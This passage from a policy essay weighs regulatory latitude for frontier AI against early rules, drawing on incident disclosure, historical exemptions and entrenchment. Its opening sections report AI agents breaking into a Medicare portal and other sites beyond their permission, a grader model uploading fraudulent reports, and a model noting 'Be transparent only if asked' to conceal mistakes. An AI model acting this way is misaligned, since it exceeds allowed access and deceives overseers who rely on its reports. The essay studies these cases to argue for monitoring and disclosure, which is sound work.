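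A society also learns less from waiting when harm can go unnoticed. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the estimated probability of disaster falls from 20 to 8 percent after 20 years without an observed disaster. If half of all disasters would go unnoticed, it falls only to 15 percent.

A lack of reported incidents can be misleading, as OpenAI's record in 2026 shows. In July its agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and the company then searched its records of earlier training and evaluation. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) counts 19 incidents that the company had published by mid-October. Most of them happened in May or June, but OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later, so it would have been a mistake to find the lack of reports at the start of July reassuring.

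Of the four incidents OpenAI published in October, three happened in June, but the company did not learn of them until August or September. In one of the four, an agent got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Its written reasoning contained repeated doubts about whether this was ethical. A second AI model grading the work did not consistently flag the behavior. In the most recent incident, on October 6, the grader itself tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

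Agents can also make their own misconduct harder to find. Forlini's earlier *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026) describes notes that an AI model left itself during training in order to conceal mistakes. One read, "Be transparent only if asked." Neither economic model includes a technology that hides evidence about itself.

In another case, OpenAI knew that its agents had made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language programming forum, but chose not to publish this. Outside researchers documented the edits first. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company's explanation that the episode was "similar to the ones we'd shared." Researchers found similar activity elsewhere, including on a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, and Fortune (2026) concluded that the behavior was more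 widespread than people had believed.

It isn't clear that any law required OpenAI to report the DseWiki edits. The European code of practice, which OpenAI signed, sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. As The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out, a wiki full of agents doesn't clearly fit either category. OpenAI now has its own disclosure framework, but it is voluntary, and Forlini notes that the company can still choose not to disclose some cases.

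Voluntary disclosure also makes it hard to compare companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, collected 24 incidents from public sources for *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, and three came from an OpenAI blog post. These counts mostly reflect which companies publish incidents, so they don't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave more often than OpenAI's or that other companies' agents never do. A government that used such figures to decide whom to regulate would penalize the company that disclosed the most.

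Still, the warnings came out within months and, as far as anyone knows, before any disaster. OpenAI published most of them itself, along with an admission that the industry has not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer," according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. Some of the evidence surfaced because agents acted where outsiders could see them, as one would expect from learning by doing. But OpenAI found much of it by going back through its records. A duty to monitor agents and keep logs would produce that kind of evidence at any level of adoption, so a government doesn't need to grant latitude to get it.

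### The Medicare breach

The best-documented of these incidents took place in Australia. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. OpenAI told the government it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. The direct harm was therefore small, which makes the case a good test of the reporting process. The table follows the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which relies on emails and text messages released in parliament.

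| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI's security team had recorded it | June 19 to August 12 at the latest | Up to 54 |
| From OpenAI's record to its email to Services Australia | August 12 to September 10 | At least 29 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | September 10 to 19 | 9 |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). The blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

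Most laws on incident reporting address only the middle stage. If a 15-day deadline like California's, counted from discovery, had applied to this kind of breach, the email would have come about two weeks earlier. The deadline would not have shortened the first 54 days, when the company apparently didn't know what its agent had done. To shorten that stage, a law would have to require developers to monitor their agents as they work.

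The government also contributed to the delay. OpenAI's email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff at Services Australia checked once a day, and another week passed before the officials responsible for AI and cybersecurity heard about it. Latitude depends on how quickly the government handles such reports as much as on the developer's candor. If an agent had been causing ongoing damage, the government would have lost three months in which to respond, and the chance of withdrawing latitude in time (q) would have been lower.

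The breach led to a government taskforce and a rapid review, and Information Age reports that it strengthened the case for an AI safety law that the government wants to introduce in 2027. This supports the claim that governments respond to evidence once they have it. But Australia will get its law at least six months after the breach, which was fortunately minor.

### Evidence that only insiders can see

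Outside evaluators sometimes see evidence that the public can't. In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which concluded that the company's research progress had accelerated and that AI was probably the main reason. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster.

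Anthropic's reason for the redaction is serious, because if the evidence would speed up competitors, publishing it could worsen the danger that METR was trying to measure. But Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping such details from competitors, and readers can't judge how much of the redaction was necessary, so they have to rely on METR. Relying on Anthropic alone would have been worse, since METR also found that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

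Government officials can read companies' confidential evidence without publishing it, as tax and drug regulators do. The European Commission and California have a legal right to some of the evidence that frontier developers hold, but Congress has given no federal agency a comparable general power. A federal policy of waiting for evidence therefore depends largely on what the companies agree to share.

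### How much evidence to demand before acting

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that this dependence distorts the whole debate. The paper agrees that evidence is indispensable, but objects to holding new rules to such a high standard of proof that governments systematically neglect some risks.

They argue that the available evidence depends partly on what companies choose to disclose about their own systems. It also depends on what researchers can study, and harms that are measurable and have happened before are easier to study than diffuse or new ones. For example, engineers can count how often a chatbot produces insults, but they can't collect statistics on a catastrophe that has never occurred. A lack of evidence may therefore mean that a risk is small, or that nobody was able or willing to study it.

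They also cite tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s, which called for more research to delay regulation. These cases show that an industry can misuse calls for evidence, but not that everyone who makes them is stalling. Scientists had substantial evidence against cigarettes by the mid-1960s, while the evidence on the most extreme AI risks is still much more disputed.

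Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell conclude that a government that wants evidence-based policy should begin with rules that produce evidence. They list 15 regulatory goals of this kind, including incident reporting, independent risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. A lack of evidence is a poor objection to these rules, because they are meant to supply the missing evidence.

Advocates of evidence-based policy have good reason to be strict about evidence. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) found that studies of misuse often failed to measure marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. If a chatbot repeats instructions that anyone can find with a search engine, restricting the chatbot prevents little harm. A government that acts on such a study may accept all the drawbacks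 of a rule without reducing the real danger.

Bommasani and colleagues (2025) reply to the charge of delay in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, arguing that evidence should inform policy and that policy should also help generate evidence. They want governments to encourage testing before release, require more disclosure of safety practices, monitor harms after release and protect outside researchers. Several of them had also worked on the California expert report that preceded SB 53. The two camps therefore largely agree on disclosure, and both disagree with anyone who cites a lack of evidence to block it.

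They still differ over rules that limit what developers may build or release, because these rules give up more benefit when the fears behind them prove wrong. The two-period example shows how much harm a strict standard of evidence can allow. The rule there gives up 4 units of benefit if AI is benign and prevents 20 units of harm if it is not, so for a single period it is worth having once the probability of harm exceeds one in six. If a government waits until harm is more likely than not, then at a probability just under one half it accepts an average loss of about 10 units from harm to avoid giving up an average of about 2 units of benefit. Waiting for that much evidence would be exactly right if the rule gave up 20 units of benefit instead of 4.

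## Whether early rules and temporary exemptions are undone in practice

Evidence of harm is useful only if the government can change its policy afterwards. The argument for latitude depends on the assumptions that early rules are hard to undo (premise 3) and that officials will end latitude in time if AI proves harmful (premise 6). In the two-period example, this means that the chance of repeal (r) is low and the chance of withdrawal (q) is high.

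Lawmakers have often written early rules for new technologies or given new industries temporary exemptions. Their record offers some evidence on both assumptions.

### Two rules that stayed

In the late 1980s, digital audio tape let people copy music without loss of quality, and record companies feared that sales would collapse. In the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, the US Congress required royalty payments on digital recorders and blank media, and a built-in system to limit copies of copies.

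Few consumers bought the digital recorders covered by the Audio Home Recording Act, so the royalties were small. In 1998 record companies and artists sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, but a federal appeals court held that the Rio didn't meet the Act's definition of a digital recorder. Another appeals court rejected a broader reading of the Act in 2020. That reading would have imposed fees and technical mandates on laptops and smartphones, according to *The D.C. Circuit Rejects Sweeping Interpretation of Audio Home Recording Act*, a post on the blog Project DisCo, though the trade group behind the blog had filed a brief on the winning side.

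Congress never repealed the Act, which seems to confirm premise 3. But keeping it has done little damage, because Congress defined the devices so narrowly that the next generation of devices fell outside the definition. If the Act had covered anything that could copy a song, it would have required a royalty on every iPod.

AI rules can miss their target in the same way. In *A Moving Target*, Leicht describes how the EU first drafted its AI Act to regulate particular uses of AI, then added thresholds for general-purpose models based on training computation. Developers then began improving models by letting them compute for longer while answering, which a training threshold doesn't measure. Leicht concludes that nobody knows enough yet to regulate AI comprehensively. But he opposed the federal moratorium on state AI laws, because a government may need to act quickly, and he supports disclosure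 rules that would make sense however the technology develops.

A narrow rule that has missed its target gives little protection but also does little harm. Premise 3 is more worrying when a broad rule stays in place. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over American land, because of sonic booms. Because the ban limited speed rather than noise, even a quieter supersonic aircraft couldn't fly at full speed from New York to Los Angeles. In June 2025, 52 years after the ban began, President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal it.

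### Three AI rules that did not

AI rules have lasted for much less time. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act to make companies report on the training and safety testing of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports in September 2024 but never issued a final rule. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

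Undoing an executive order takes only a signature. Undoing a statute also takes legislative votes, but once Colorado's legislators had agreed on a replacement for the state's AI Act, the state enacted it in less than two weeks. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), sponsors introduced the bill on May 1, 2026, the Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and the governor signed it on May 14.

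Reaching that agreement had taken two years. Governor Jared Polis complained about the original act's complexity when he signed it in 2024, and soon formed a group to revise it. Attempts to amend it failed in 2025, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), although legislators moved its start from February to June 30, 2026. After xAI sued, the state attorney general agreed to delay enforcement, and a federal court made the delay binding until two weeks after it ruled on xAI's request for an injunction. The order, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), also covered any replacement that the legislature passed that session.

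The new law no longer requires the risk-management programs and impact assessments that companies had found most burdensome. A company must still tell people when an automated system will materially influence a decision about, for example, their job or loan. If the decision goes against them, the company must explain the system's role within 30 days and, where commercially reasonable, have a person reconsider it.

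These duties start on January 1, 2027, so the original act never took effect (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Business groups want more time even for the milder version. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked the state to wait at least twelve months after publishing its final rules. In the October draft, the attorney general kept the January date but promised to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations."

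The EU postponed its rules for "high-risk" AI systems instead of repealing them. Its AI Act imposes special duties on these systems, which include those used in hiring, education and credit, and most of the duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced the final vote, on June 29, to postpone them until December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems built into products. The amendment took effect on July 27, six days before the old deadline.

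Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A company that follows the official standards can presume that it complies with the Act. But the bodies writing them missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), and had published only one standard by October 2026. The EU had made rules that companies didn't yet know how to follow, which supports the complaint that legislators moved too early.

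Some European duties became stricter at the same time. The amendment bans AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, and gives companies three months instead of six to start marking AI-generated content. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against reading the amendment as a broad pause. The amendment also kept the separate duties for the most powerful general-purpose models, and these duties matter most to frontier developers.

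A supporter of latitude can fairly reply that postponing a rule does not repeal it. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real." If so, the EU will impose nearly the same burden in 2027 and 2028.

| Rule | Adopted | What happened | Had it taken effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ban on supersonic flight over land | 1973 | President ordered its repeal after 52 years | Yes |
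| US royalties on digital recorders | 1992 | Still law, but does not cover MP3 players | Yes |
| US reporting duty for large AI models | 2023 | President revoked it after 15 months | In part |
| Colorado AI Act | 2024 | Legislature replaced it after two years | No |
| EU duties for high-risk AI | 2024 | Legislators postponed them after two years | No |

The two rules that fully took effect lasted for decades, while lawmakers changed the others before companies had built their business around complying. Five cases are too few to establish that rules tend to last once companies have adapted to them, but the pattern is plausible. A supporter of latitude could accept that governments often abandon rules before they take effect and still expect established rules to stay.

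The three AI cases also aren't independent. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links Colorado's reversal to the same worry about overregulation that motivated the Trump administration's campaign against state laws and the EU's delay. The three cases may reflect a single political shift between 2024 and 2026, and a shift in the other direction could make the next set of rules much harder to remove.

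### The spaceflight learning period

ICLE cites spaceflight as the precedent for its policy of "strategic forbearance" toward AI. In 2004, the year the first private spacecraft carried a person into space, Congress barred the FAA from regulating the safety of people aboard commercial spacecraft. This "learning period" was supposed to last eight years. Congress has since extended it seven times, sometimes by only a few months, according to the dates in the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025). The ban now runs until January 1, 2028, 23 years after it began.

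The first extension, in 2012, was easy to defend because there had been so few flights to learn from. Only 15 crewed commercial flights took place from 2004 to 2020. The annual number then rose from one in 2020 to 12 in 2023, according to GAO's *Commercial Space Transportation* (2024), a report by Congress's audit agency. By May 2025 the total had reached 51.

Congress had also asked for an independent opinion on when to end the ban, and in 2023 the RAND Corporation, a research organization, recommended letting it lapse. RAND found that much work remained on the industry's voluntary safety standards, and did not find that the ban had helped produce them. The same year, the FAA told Congress that both the agency and the industry were ready for a new safety framework.

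The companies disagreed. Every operator on the FAA's advisory committee called the learning period crucial, and the committee said the industry would not be ready for regulation until flights were routine, "which could take decades." A SpaceX executive warned that premature rules might freeze designs at an early stage and slow the development of safer ones. In December 2024 Congress extended the learning period by three years through the annual defense bill.

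The companies' warning may have been right, but nobody had decided in advance what evidence would show that the learning period should end. The FAA had published a list of signs of readiness, including the number of operators and evidence of unsafe flights, but had set no target for any of them. RAND judged that such a list couldn't support a valid assessment. In April 2025, an industry committee that the FAA had set up found that there was still no "urgent need for a new safety framework," according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026).

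The law does let the FAA act early if a design or practice kills or seriously injures someone aboard, or creates a high risk of doing so. In October 2014, a Virgin Galactic spacecraft broke up during a test flight, killing one pilot and injuring the other. That was one failure in 36 suborbital flights, or 2.8 percent. By comparison, American airlines had fewer than 0.15 accidents per 100,000 scheduled flights in 2023. The FAA issued no new rules after the crash, but this is only weak evidence of a low q, because the federal investigators who studied the accident didn't recommend any either.

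Ending the ban also won't immediately produce a rule. The FAA estimated in 2023 that publishing one would take about five years from the start of the industry committee's work. It had allowed that committee 18 months, so if the remaining steps take as long as planned and begin when the ban expires, the FAA would publish a final rule around the middle of 2031. Five years is a long time in AI. OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT five years before December 2026.

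The FAA could shorten this by preparing during the ban, and it had begun to. But it was short of staff, and GAO found that it lacked enough suitable candidates for four of the ten human-spaceflight jobs it was trying to fill. A government that plans to regulate later has to hire the people who will write the rules well before it needs them.

### Consent and bystanders

The spaceflight ban applies mainly to risks that people accept for themselves. The FAA's *Human Space Flight* explains that an operator must tell passengers in writing that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe, describe its safety record and give them a chance to ask questions. Passengers must then sign a consent form and waive claims against the operator.

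Congress never gave companies similar freedom to endanger people on the ground. To get the FAA license required for each kind of launch, an operator must show that it can fly without endangering uninvolved people or their property. It must also complete a successful test flight before carrying passengers. The FAA can even regulate the crew's training and medical fitness, because a pilot who faints could crash and hurt people on the ground.

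Many of the risks of frontier AI fall on people who never agreed to them, such as patients whose hospital loses its records to an AI-assisted cyberattack, who may never have used the model. If Congress followed the spaceflight precedent closely, it would let people accept risks to themselves from AI, but would require a developer to show before release that its model didn't unreasonably endanger anyone else. Neither California nor New York requires that much. The spaceflight precedent, ICLE's best for forbearance, is therefore a reasonable argument against heavy regulation of AI tutors or companions for consenting adults, but it is also an argument for fairly strict rules on models that could help attack a power grid.

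### Nuclear liability, internet taxes and Section 230

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the oldest of the well-known American exemptions, limited what the nuclear industry could owe after a reactor accident, including to bystanders. Private insurers would pay the first $60 million and the government up to $500 million more, and victims could recover nothing beyond that. Congress set a ten-year term, expecting that by then reactors would have a safety record on which insurers could base ordinary coverage. It has renewed the law several times, most recently in 2024, and the current term ends in December 2065.

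Congress has kept the exemption but made the industry bear much more of the risk. In 1975 it began to replace the government's share with payments from reactor owners. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the next renewal raised the total available to victims of an accident to about $7 billion. By 2024 the figure was about $16 billion, more than double the original limit after adjusting for inflation.

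The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 is the closest parallel to federal preemption of state AI laws. It barred states and cities from taxing internet access or imposing special taxes on online commerce for three years. Congress extended the ban several times, once after it had lapsed for about a year, and made it permanent in 2016. The Great American AI Act would also have blocked state AI laws for an initial three years.

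Congress passed Section 230, the liability shield for websites, in 1996 with no end date. Over the next quarter century, it narrowed the law substantially only once. In 2011 a federal court relied on Section 230 to dismiss a suit by a girl whose trafficker had advertised her on Backpage, a classified-ads site. More suits and a Senate investigation followed, but Congress didn't create an exception for sex trafficking until April 2018. Days before the exception became law, federal agents seized Backpage under existing criminal law.

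The seizure supports the claim that general law still works under an exemption. But the exception took seven years and covered only one kind of harm, which suggests that an exemption is unlikely to be withdrawn in time.

| Exemption | Began | Original term | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear liability limit | 1957 | 10 years | Runs to the end of 2065, with a higher limit |
| Internet tax ban | 1998 | 3 years | Permanent since 2016 |
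| Spaceflight learning period | 2004 | 8 years | Runs to January 1, 2028 |

### Did the exemptions succeed?

Congress may have kept renewing these exemptions because they worked. No passenger on an American commercial spacecraft had died by November 2026, and SpaceX now carries NASA's astronauts to the International Space Station. Online commerce grew enormously under the tax ban, and websites that depend on users' posts could hardly have grown as they did if every post had exposed them to a lawsuit.

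*How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2025) makes the general case for legal protection, citing innovations with limited liability such as COVID vaccines, SpaceX launches, cell phone towers and social media. On this view, legal protection helped these industries grow, and a government that exposed AI developers to ordinary liability would be ignoring what worked.

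The list is suggestive, but it contains only successes. Nuclear power also had a liability limit, yet American utilities nearly stopped ordering reactors in the late 1970s. Software, which the foundation calls the most important example, grew for decades with little liability even though no single statute gave it a general exemption. To learn how much exemptions help, researchers would have to compare similar products with and without one, as Galasso and Luo did for medical implants. Their evidence that patenting recovered after Congress protected suppliers supports exemptions better than a list of famous companies does.

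Only cases in which serious harm appeared can provide much evidence about q. If commercial spaceflight has been safe enough, Congress didn't fail to act on a danger by extending the ban. The same may be true of the internet tax ban, whose main cost is lost revenue for states.

### What the record suggests about q and r

The record is also small and biased toward laws that lasted. People cite Section 230 and Price-Anderson because these laws are famous, partly for having lasted. An exemption that expired on time would be less likely to appear in a debate about AI. Even if half of all temporary exemptions ended on schedule, three picked at random would have a one-in-eight chance of all lasting longer.

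Some freedoms do end after an industry has become powerful. Until 2018, states generally couldn't make a retailer collect sales tax unless it had a physical presence in the state, which gave online sellers an advantage over local shops. The Supreme Court abandoned the rule when online retail was already a huge business, but only 26 years after reaffirming it in 1992.

These cases offer little support for a high q when harms build up gradually. The FAA added no rules after the Virgin Galactic crash. Congress raised the liability limit after Three Mile Island but did not remove it, and took years to create one exception after the Backpage cases. None of these three responses was both fast and complete. The export-control directive of June 2026, issued two months after Mythos, shows that q could be higher when a danger looks like an emergency.

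The evidence on r is harder to interpret, because r is the chance of repeal after a rule has proved unnecessary. Nobody had enough experience with Biden's reporting duty, Colorado's act or the EU's high-risk duties to know whether they were unnecessary. Governments loosened them for other reasons, including political opposition, compliance costs and missing standards, and might have done so even if the rules had been needed.

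That possibility helps the case for latitude, because the two-period example assumed that a rule always stays if AI proves harmful. Let w be the probability that the government removes it anyway. Society then loses 20 units in the harmful case, which has a probability of 0.2, so starting with the rule is worth 4w less. This lowers the threshold for latitude by w, which makes latitude the better start if

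q > 0.4 + 0.8r − w.

If r and w are both one half, the q needed to justify latitude is 0.3 instead of 0.8. A rule that the next government may repeal for any reason offers much less protection.

However, a government that drops needed rules for political reasons may manage latitude just as badly. Suppose its second decision is a coin toss, regardless of the evidence or its first policy. The second period then has the same expected value under either starting policy, so the early rule comes out ahead by 0.8 units, its advantage in the first period. Political unpredictability favors latitude only if the government is more careful about withdrawing latitude than about repealing rules, and the record contains no evidence of that.

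The chance of repeal also depends on who wants it. Colorado's act burdened existing companies that could pay lawyers. The supersonic ban had few such opponents for most of the time it was in force, because hardly anyone was building supersonic airliners. A duty on the largest AI developers to publish safety plans is more like Colorado's act, because those developers can campaign for repeal if the duty proves useless. Premise 3 is more convincing for a costly licensing system that keeps new developers out, because the excluded companies might never be founded and established developers would have a reason to defend the system.

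## How frontier AI systems and their developers become entrenched

Governments have rarely withdrawn exemptions quickly. Critics of latitude expect it to be even harder to withdraw for frontier AI, because the systems spread and their developers grow stronger while the government waits. If they are right, the chance of withdrawal (q) falls the longer latitude lasts, so a government can't estimate it at the start as a fixed number.

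### Entrenchment and accountability

Entrenchment is the process by which a system, a firm or an exemption becomes too difficult or too powerful to displace. In *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, Levinson and Sachs (2015) call a policy entrenched only if something prevents a change that the majority now wants. They point out that laws against murder endure because people still want them, so lasting a long time isn't enough. By that test, a chatbot with a billion satisfied users isn't entrenched, but it would be if most of them wanted to leave and couldn't, or if voters wanted to restrict it and no legislature was able to.

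Another legal test for entrenchment is whether an arrangement is harder to change than it was to create. Latitude meets this test too easily for the test to be useful here. It usually begins when a legislature does nothing, and passing almost any law is harder than doing nothing.

Accountability is a developer's duty to disclose and explain its conduct to someone able to impose consequences. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* describes it as a relationship between an actor and a "forum," such as a court or a parliament, that can question the actor and pass judgment. A company that publishes long reports is open, but it isn't accountable if nobody can question it or impose consequences.

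Critics of latitude fear a developer as hard to replace as a city's water company and as secretive as a small start-up. The water company is entrenched because nobody is going to lay a second set of pipes, but a public commission can inspect its books, refuse a price increase and fine it. The start-up may tell nobody how it trained its model, but its customers can replace it in an afternoon.

### The Collingridge dilemma

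In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described why societies struggle to control new inventions. At first people can still change a technology but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow," he wrote, in a passage quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

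*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that the wide use that reveals a harm also makes it difficult to remove. Supporters of latitude can therefore argue that too little is known about harms early on, while critics can argue that those harms will be harder to remove later.

A simple formula, invented for illustration, shows how much this could matter. Suppose a harmful technology has reached a share x of its full adoption. The chance that its harm has come to light is x. The chance that the government can still end it is 1 − kx, where k is the share of the government's power to act that full adoption destroys. If the two chances are independent, then

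q = x(1 − kx).

If full adoption destroys all of the government's power (k = 1), q peaks at only 25 percent, when adoption is halfway. In the two-period example, latitude needed a q above 40 percent to beat even a permanent rule. If full adoption destroys only a fifth of that power, q can reach 80 percent. The case for latitude therefore depends on how fast entrenchment happens as well as how much people learn. Tests that reveal harm before wide adoption would help, because the government could then act while adoption (x) was still low.

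Collingridge recommended technologies whose mistakes people can find quickly and correct cheaply, and he wanted societies to keep several alternatives available. He didn't conclude that governments should restrict every new technology early. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers often cite the dilemma but rarely engage with the rest of his work.

Frontier AI partly meets Collingridge's standard. A developer can correct a model on its own servers overnight, but only a few companies can build the largest models, which require expensive, specialized equipment. Collingridge thought that a society had fewer options when it depended on a few very large units than when it depended on many small ones.

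### Increasing returns in markets and politics

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the economist Brian Arthur (1983) explained how a technology can become hard to displace even if nobody plans it. He imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. When one side happens to get far enough ahead, everyone joins it, and paying a few drivers to change sides would then achieve nothing.

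In Arthur's model, two technologies compete for customers who arrive in random order and choose only once. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Suppose a customer who prefers A values it at 10 and B at 8 before anyone has adopted either, and each earlier adopter adds 0.1 to a technology's value. Once B is more than 20 customers ahead, even customers who prefer A will choose B, so B's lead can only grow. To get one such customer to choose A, a government would have to pay just over 2 when B leads by 40 customers, 8 when it leads by 100 and 98 when it leads by 1,000.

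Arthur concluded in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) that an economy can get stuck with an inferior technology that ordinary taxes or subsidies won't easily dislodge. Railways are an example. *Path Dependence* notes that a track gauge is worth more to a railway if its neighbors use the same one.

Arthur's model fits frontier AI only in part, because customers in the model choose once, while a business that uses a chatbot over the internet can switch suppliers next month. The model may better describe how a society commits itself to AI in general, by redesigning schools and offices around it, than how it commits to one company.

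Levinson and Sachs describe a similar effect in politics, which they call "functional" entrenchment, as opposed to "formal" entrenchment through rules about voting or repeal. No special law protects Social Security, the American public pension, from repeal, but the program created millions of beneficiaries with a reason to defend it, as President Franklin Roosevelt intended. An exemption for AI developers could work the same way, since it helps create large companies with a reason to keep it.

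### Weights that nobody can recall

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, neither the developer nor a government can retrieve all the copies, just as nobody could recall ARTEX after it left GitHub.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the best models with published weights are about four months behind the best closed ones. A dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model in April might therefore be available to download in August. Only the June export-control directive bound a frontier developer that quickly, and it covered two closed models. The four-month lag is an average, so a particular ability may spread faster or more slowly.

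Mozilla reports that US policymakers debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Mozilla favors open models because their users own them. For example, a Māori-language broadcaster in New Zealand builds its own speech models under a license that keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. Publishing a model's weights makes its abilities almost impossible to withdraw, but it also makes it easier to replace any one company.

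### Users and public services that depend on a system

AI gained 1.2 billion consumer users within three years, according to a Microsoft figure cited in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025). Business customers are also spending more. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose 38 percent in two months, from $47 billion in May 2026 to $65 billion in July, according to a Financial Times report cited in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

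Revenue is a poor measure of dependence, because a customer can spend a lot and still be able to leave. Better evidence is scarce. Wan and colleagues found that companies disclose especially little about how people use their models and what effects the models have, so a government may not know which hospitals would struggle if a model became unavailable.

Governments can also become dependent on the AI systems they buy. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, cites the technology chief of Palantir, a data-analysis company, who said in 2021 that the company aimed to become "the US government's central operating system." A government that relies on a supplier for tax or health records can't order it to stop unless a replacement is ready. Officials may also be reluctant to reveal how they use such a system, especially for surveillance, and trade-secret law can protect the supplier from public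 scrutiny.

Veitch goes further and argues that autonomous AI is moving beyond the reach of law, because an algorithm isn't a legal person and doesn't respond to punishment. This is too strong. A dog isn't a legal person either, but courts can make its owner pay for a bite. The argument is more convincing for AI agents that run on decentralized networks, which may have no owner to sue. Frontier developers are companies with offices and bank accounts, and the June directive showed that the US government can still cut off some of their users.

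### Investment that makes restraint costly

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026. The Associated Press put the base offering at about $81 billion and the company's value after one day of trading at roughly $1.75 trillion (*Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). Fortune reported that a securities filing disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate.

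A company in this position can't easily decide to slow down, because it would still have to pay its bills. The thirteen-year figure overstates the difficulty if revenue keeps growing quickly, and the company might resell computing capacity it didn't need. Still, a long pause would hurt Anthropic much more now than when it was a small research company.

The timing of a rule also affects who will oppose it. Suppose a new duty would reduce the company's value by 5 percent. If Congress had announced the duty before the offering, investors could have paid about $79 a share instead of $83 and lost nothing when it took effect. If Congress imposes the same duty unexpectedly after the first day of trading, shareholders lose nearly $88 billion. Many of them may be pension savers who would then have a reason to think about AI policy for the first time.

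Going public also makes a company more accountable in one respect. Securities law requires it to disclose its finances and major risks, and investors can sue if it misleads them. The public knows about the $895 billion because of that law, though the law exists to protect investors rather than people an AI system might harm.

### Political influence

American companies and their investors can spend unlimited amounts on elections through super PACs, which campaign for or against candidates without giving them money directly. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts the combined spending of cryptocurrency and AI super PACs on the 2026 midterms at $250 million. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), the AI groups aim to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who promote them.

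That description fits Leading the Future, the largest AI network, better than its rival Public First. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two together spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, the state legislator behind New York's RAISE Act. Bores lost a Democratic primary for the US House in June, but said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI."

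Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans supported by the AI super PACs lost in November. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts." White found that most of the crypto and AI money in competitive races backed losing candidates.

But these losses are weak evidence of what the money could have achieved. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that the AI groups changed tactics because of a backlash in both parties. By late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and Leading the Future still had $34 million in cash at its last report. Spending can also influence legislation without winning an election. A legislator who saw what happened to Bores may decide not to write an AI bill, and campaign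 records won't include that decision.

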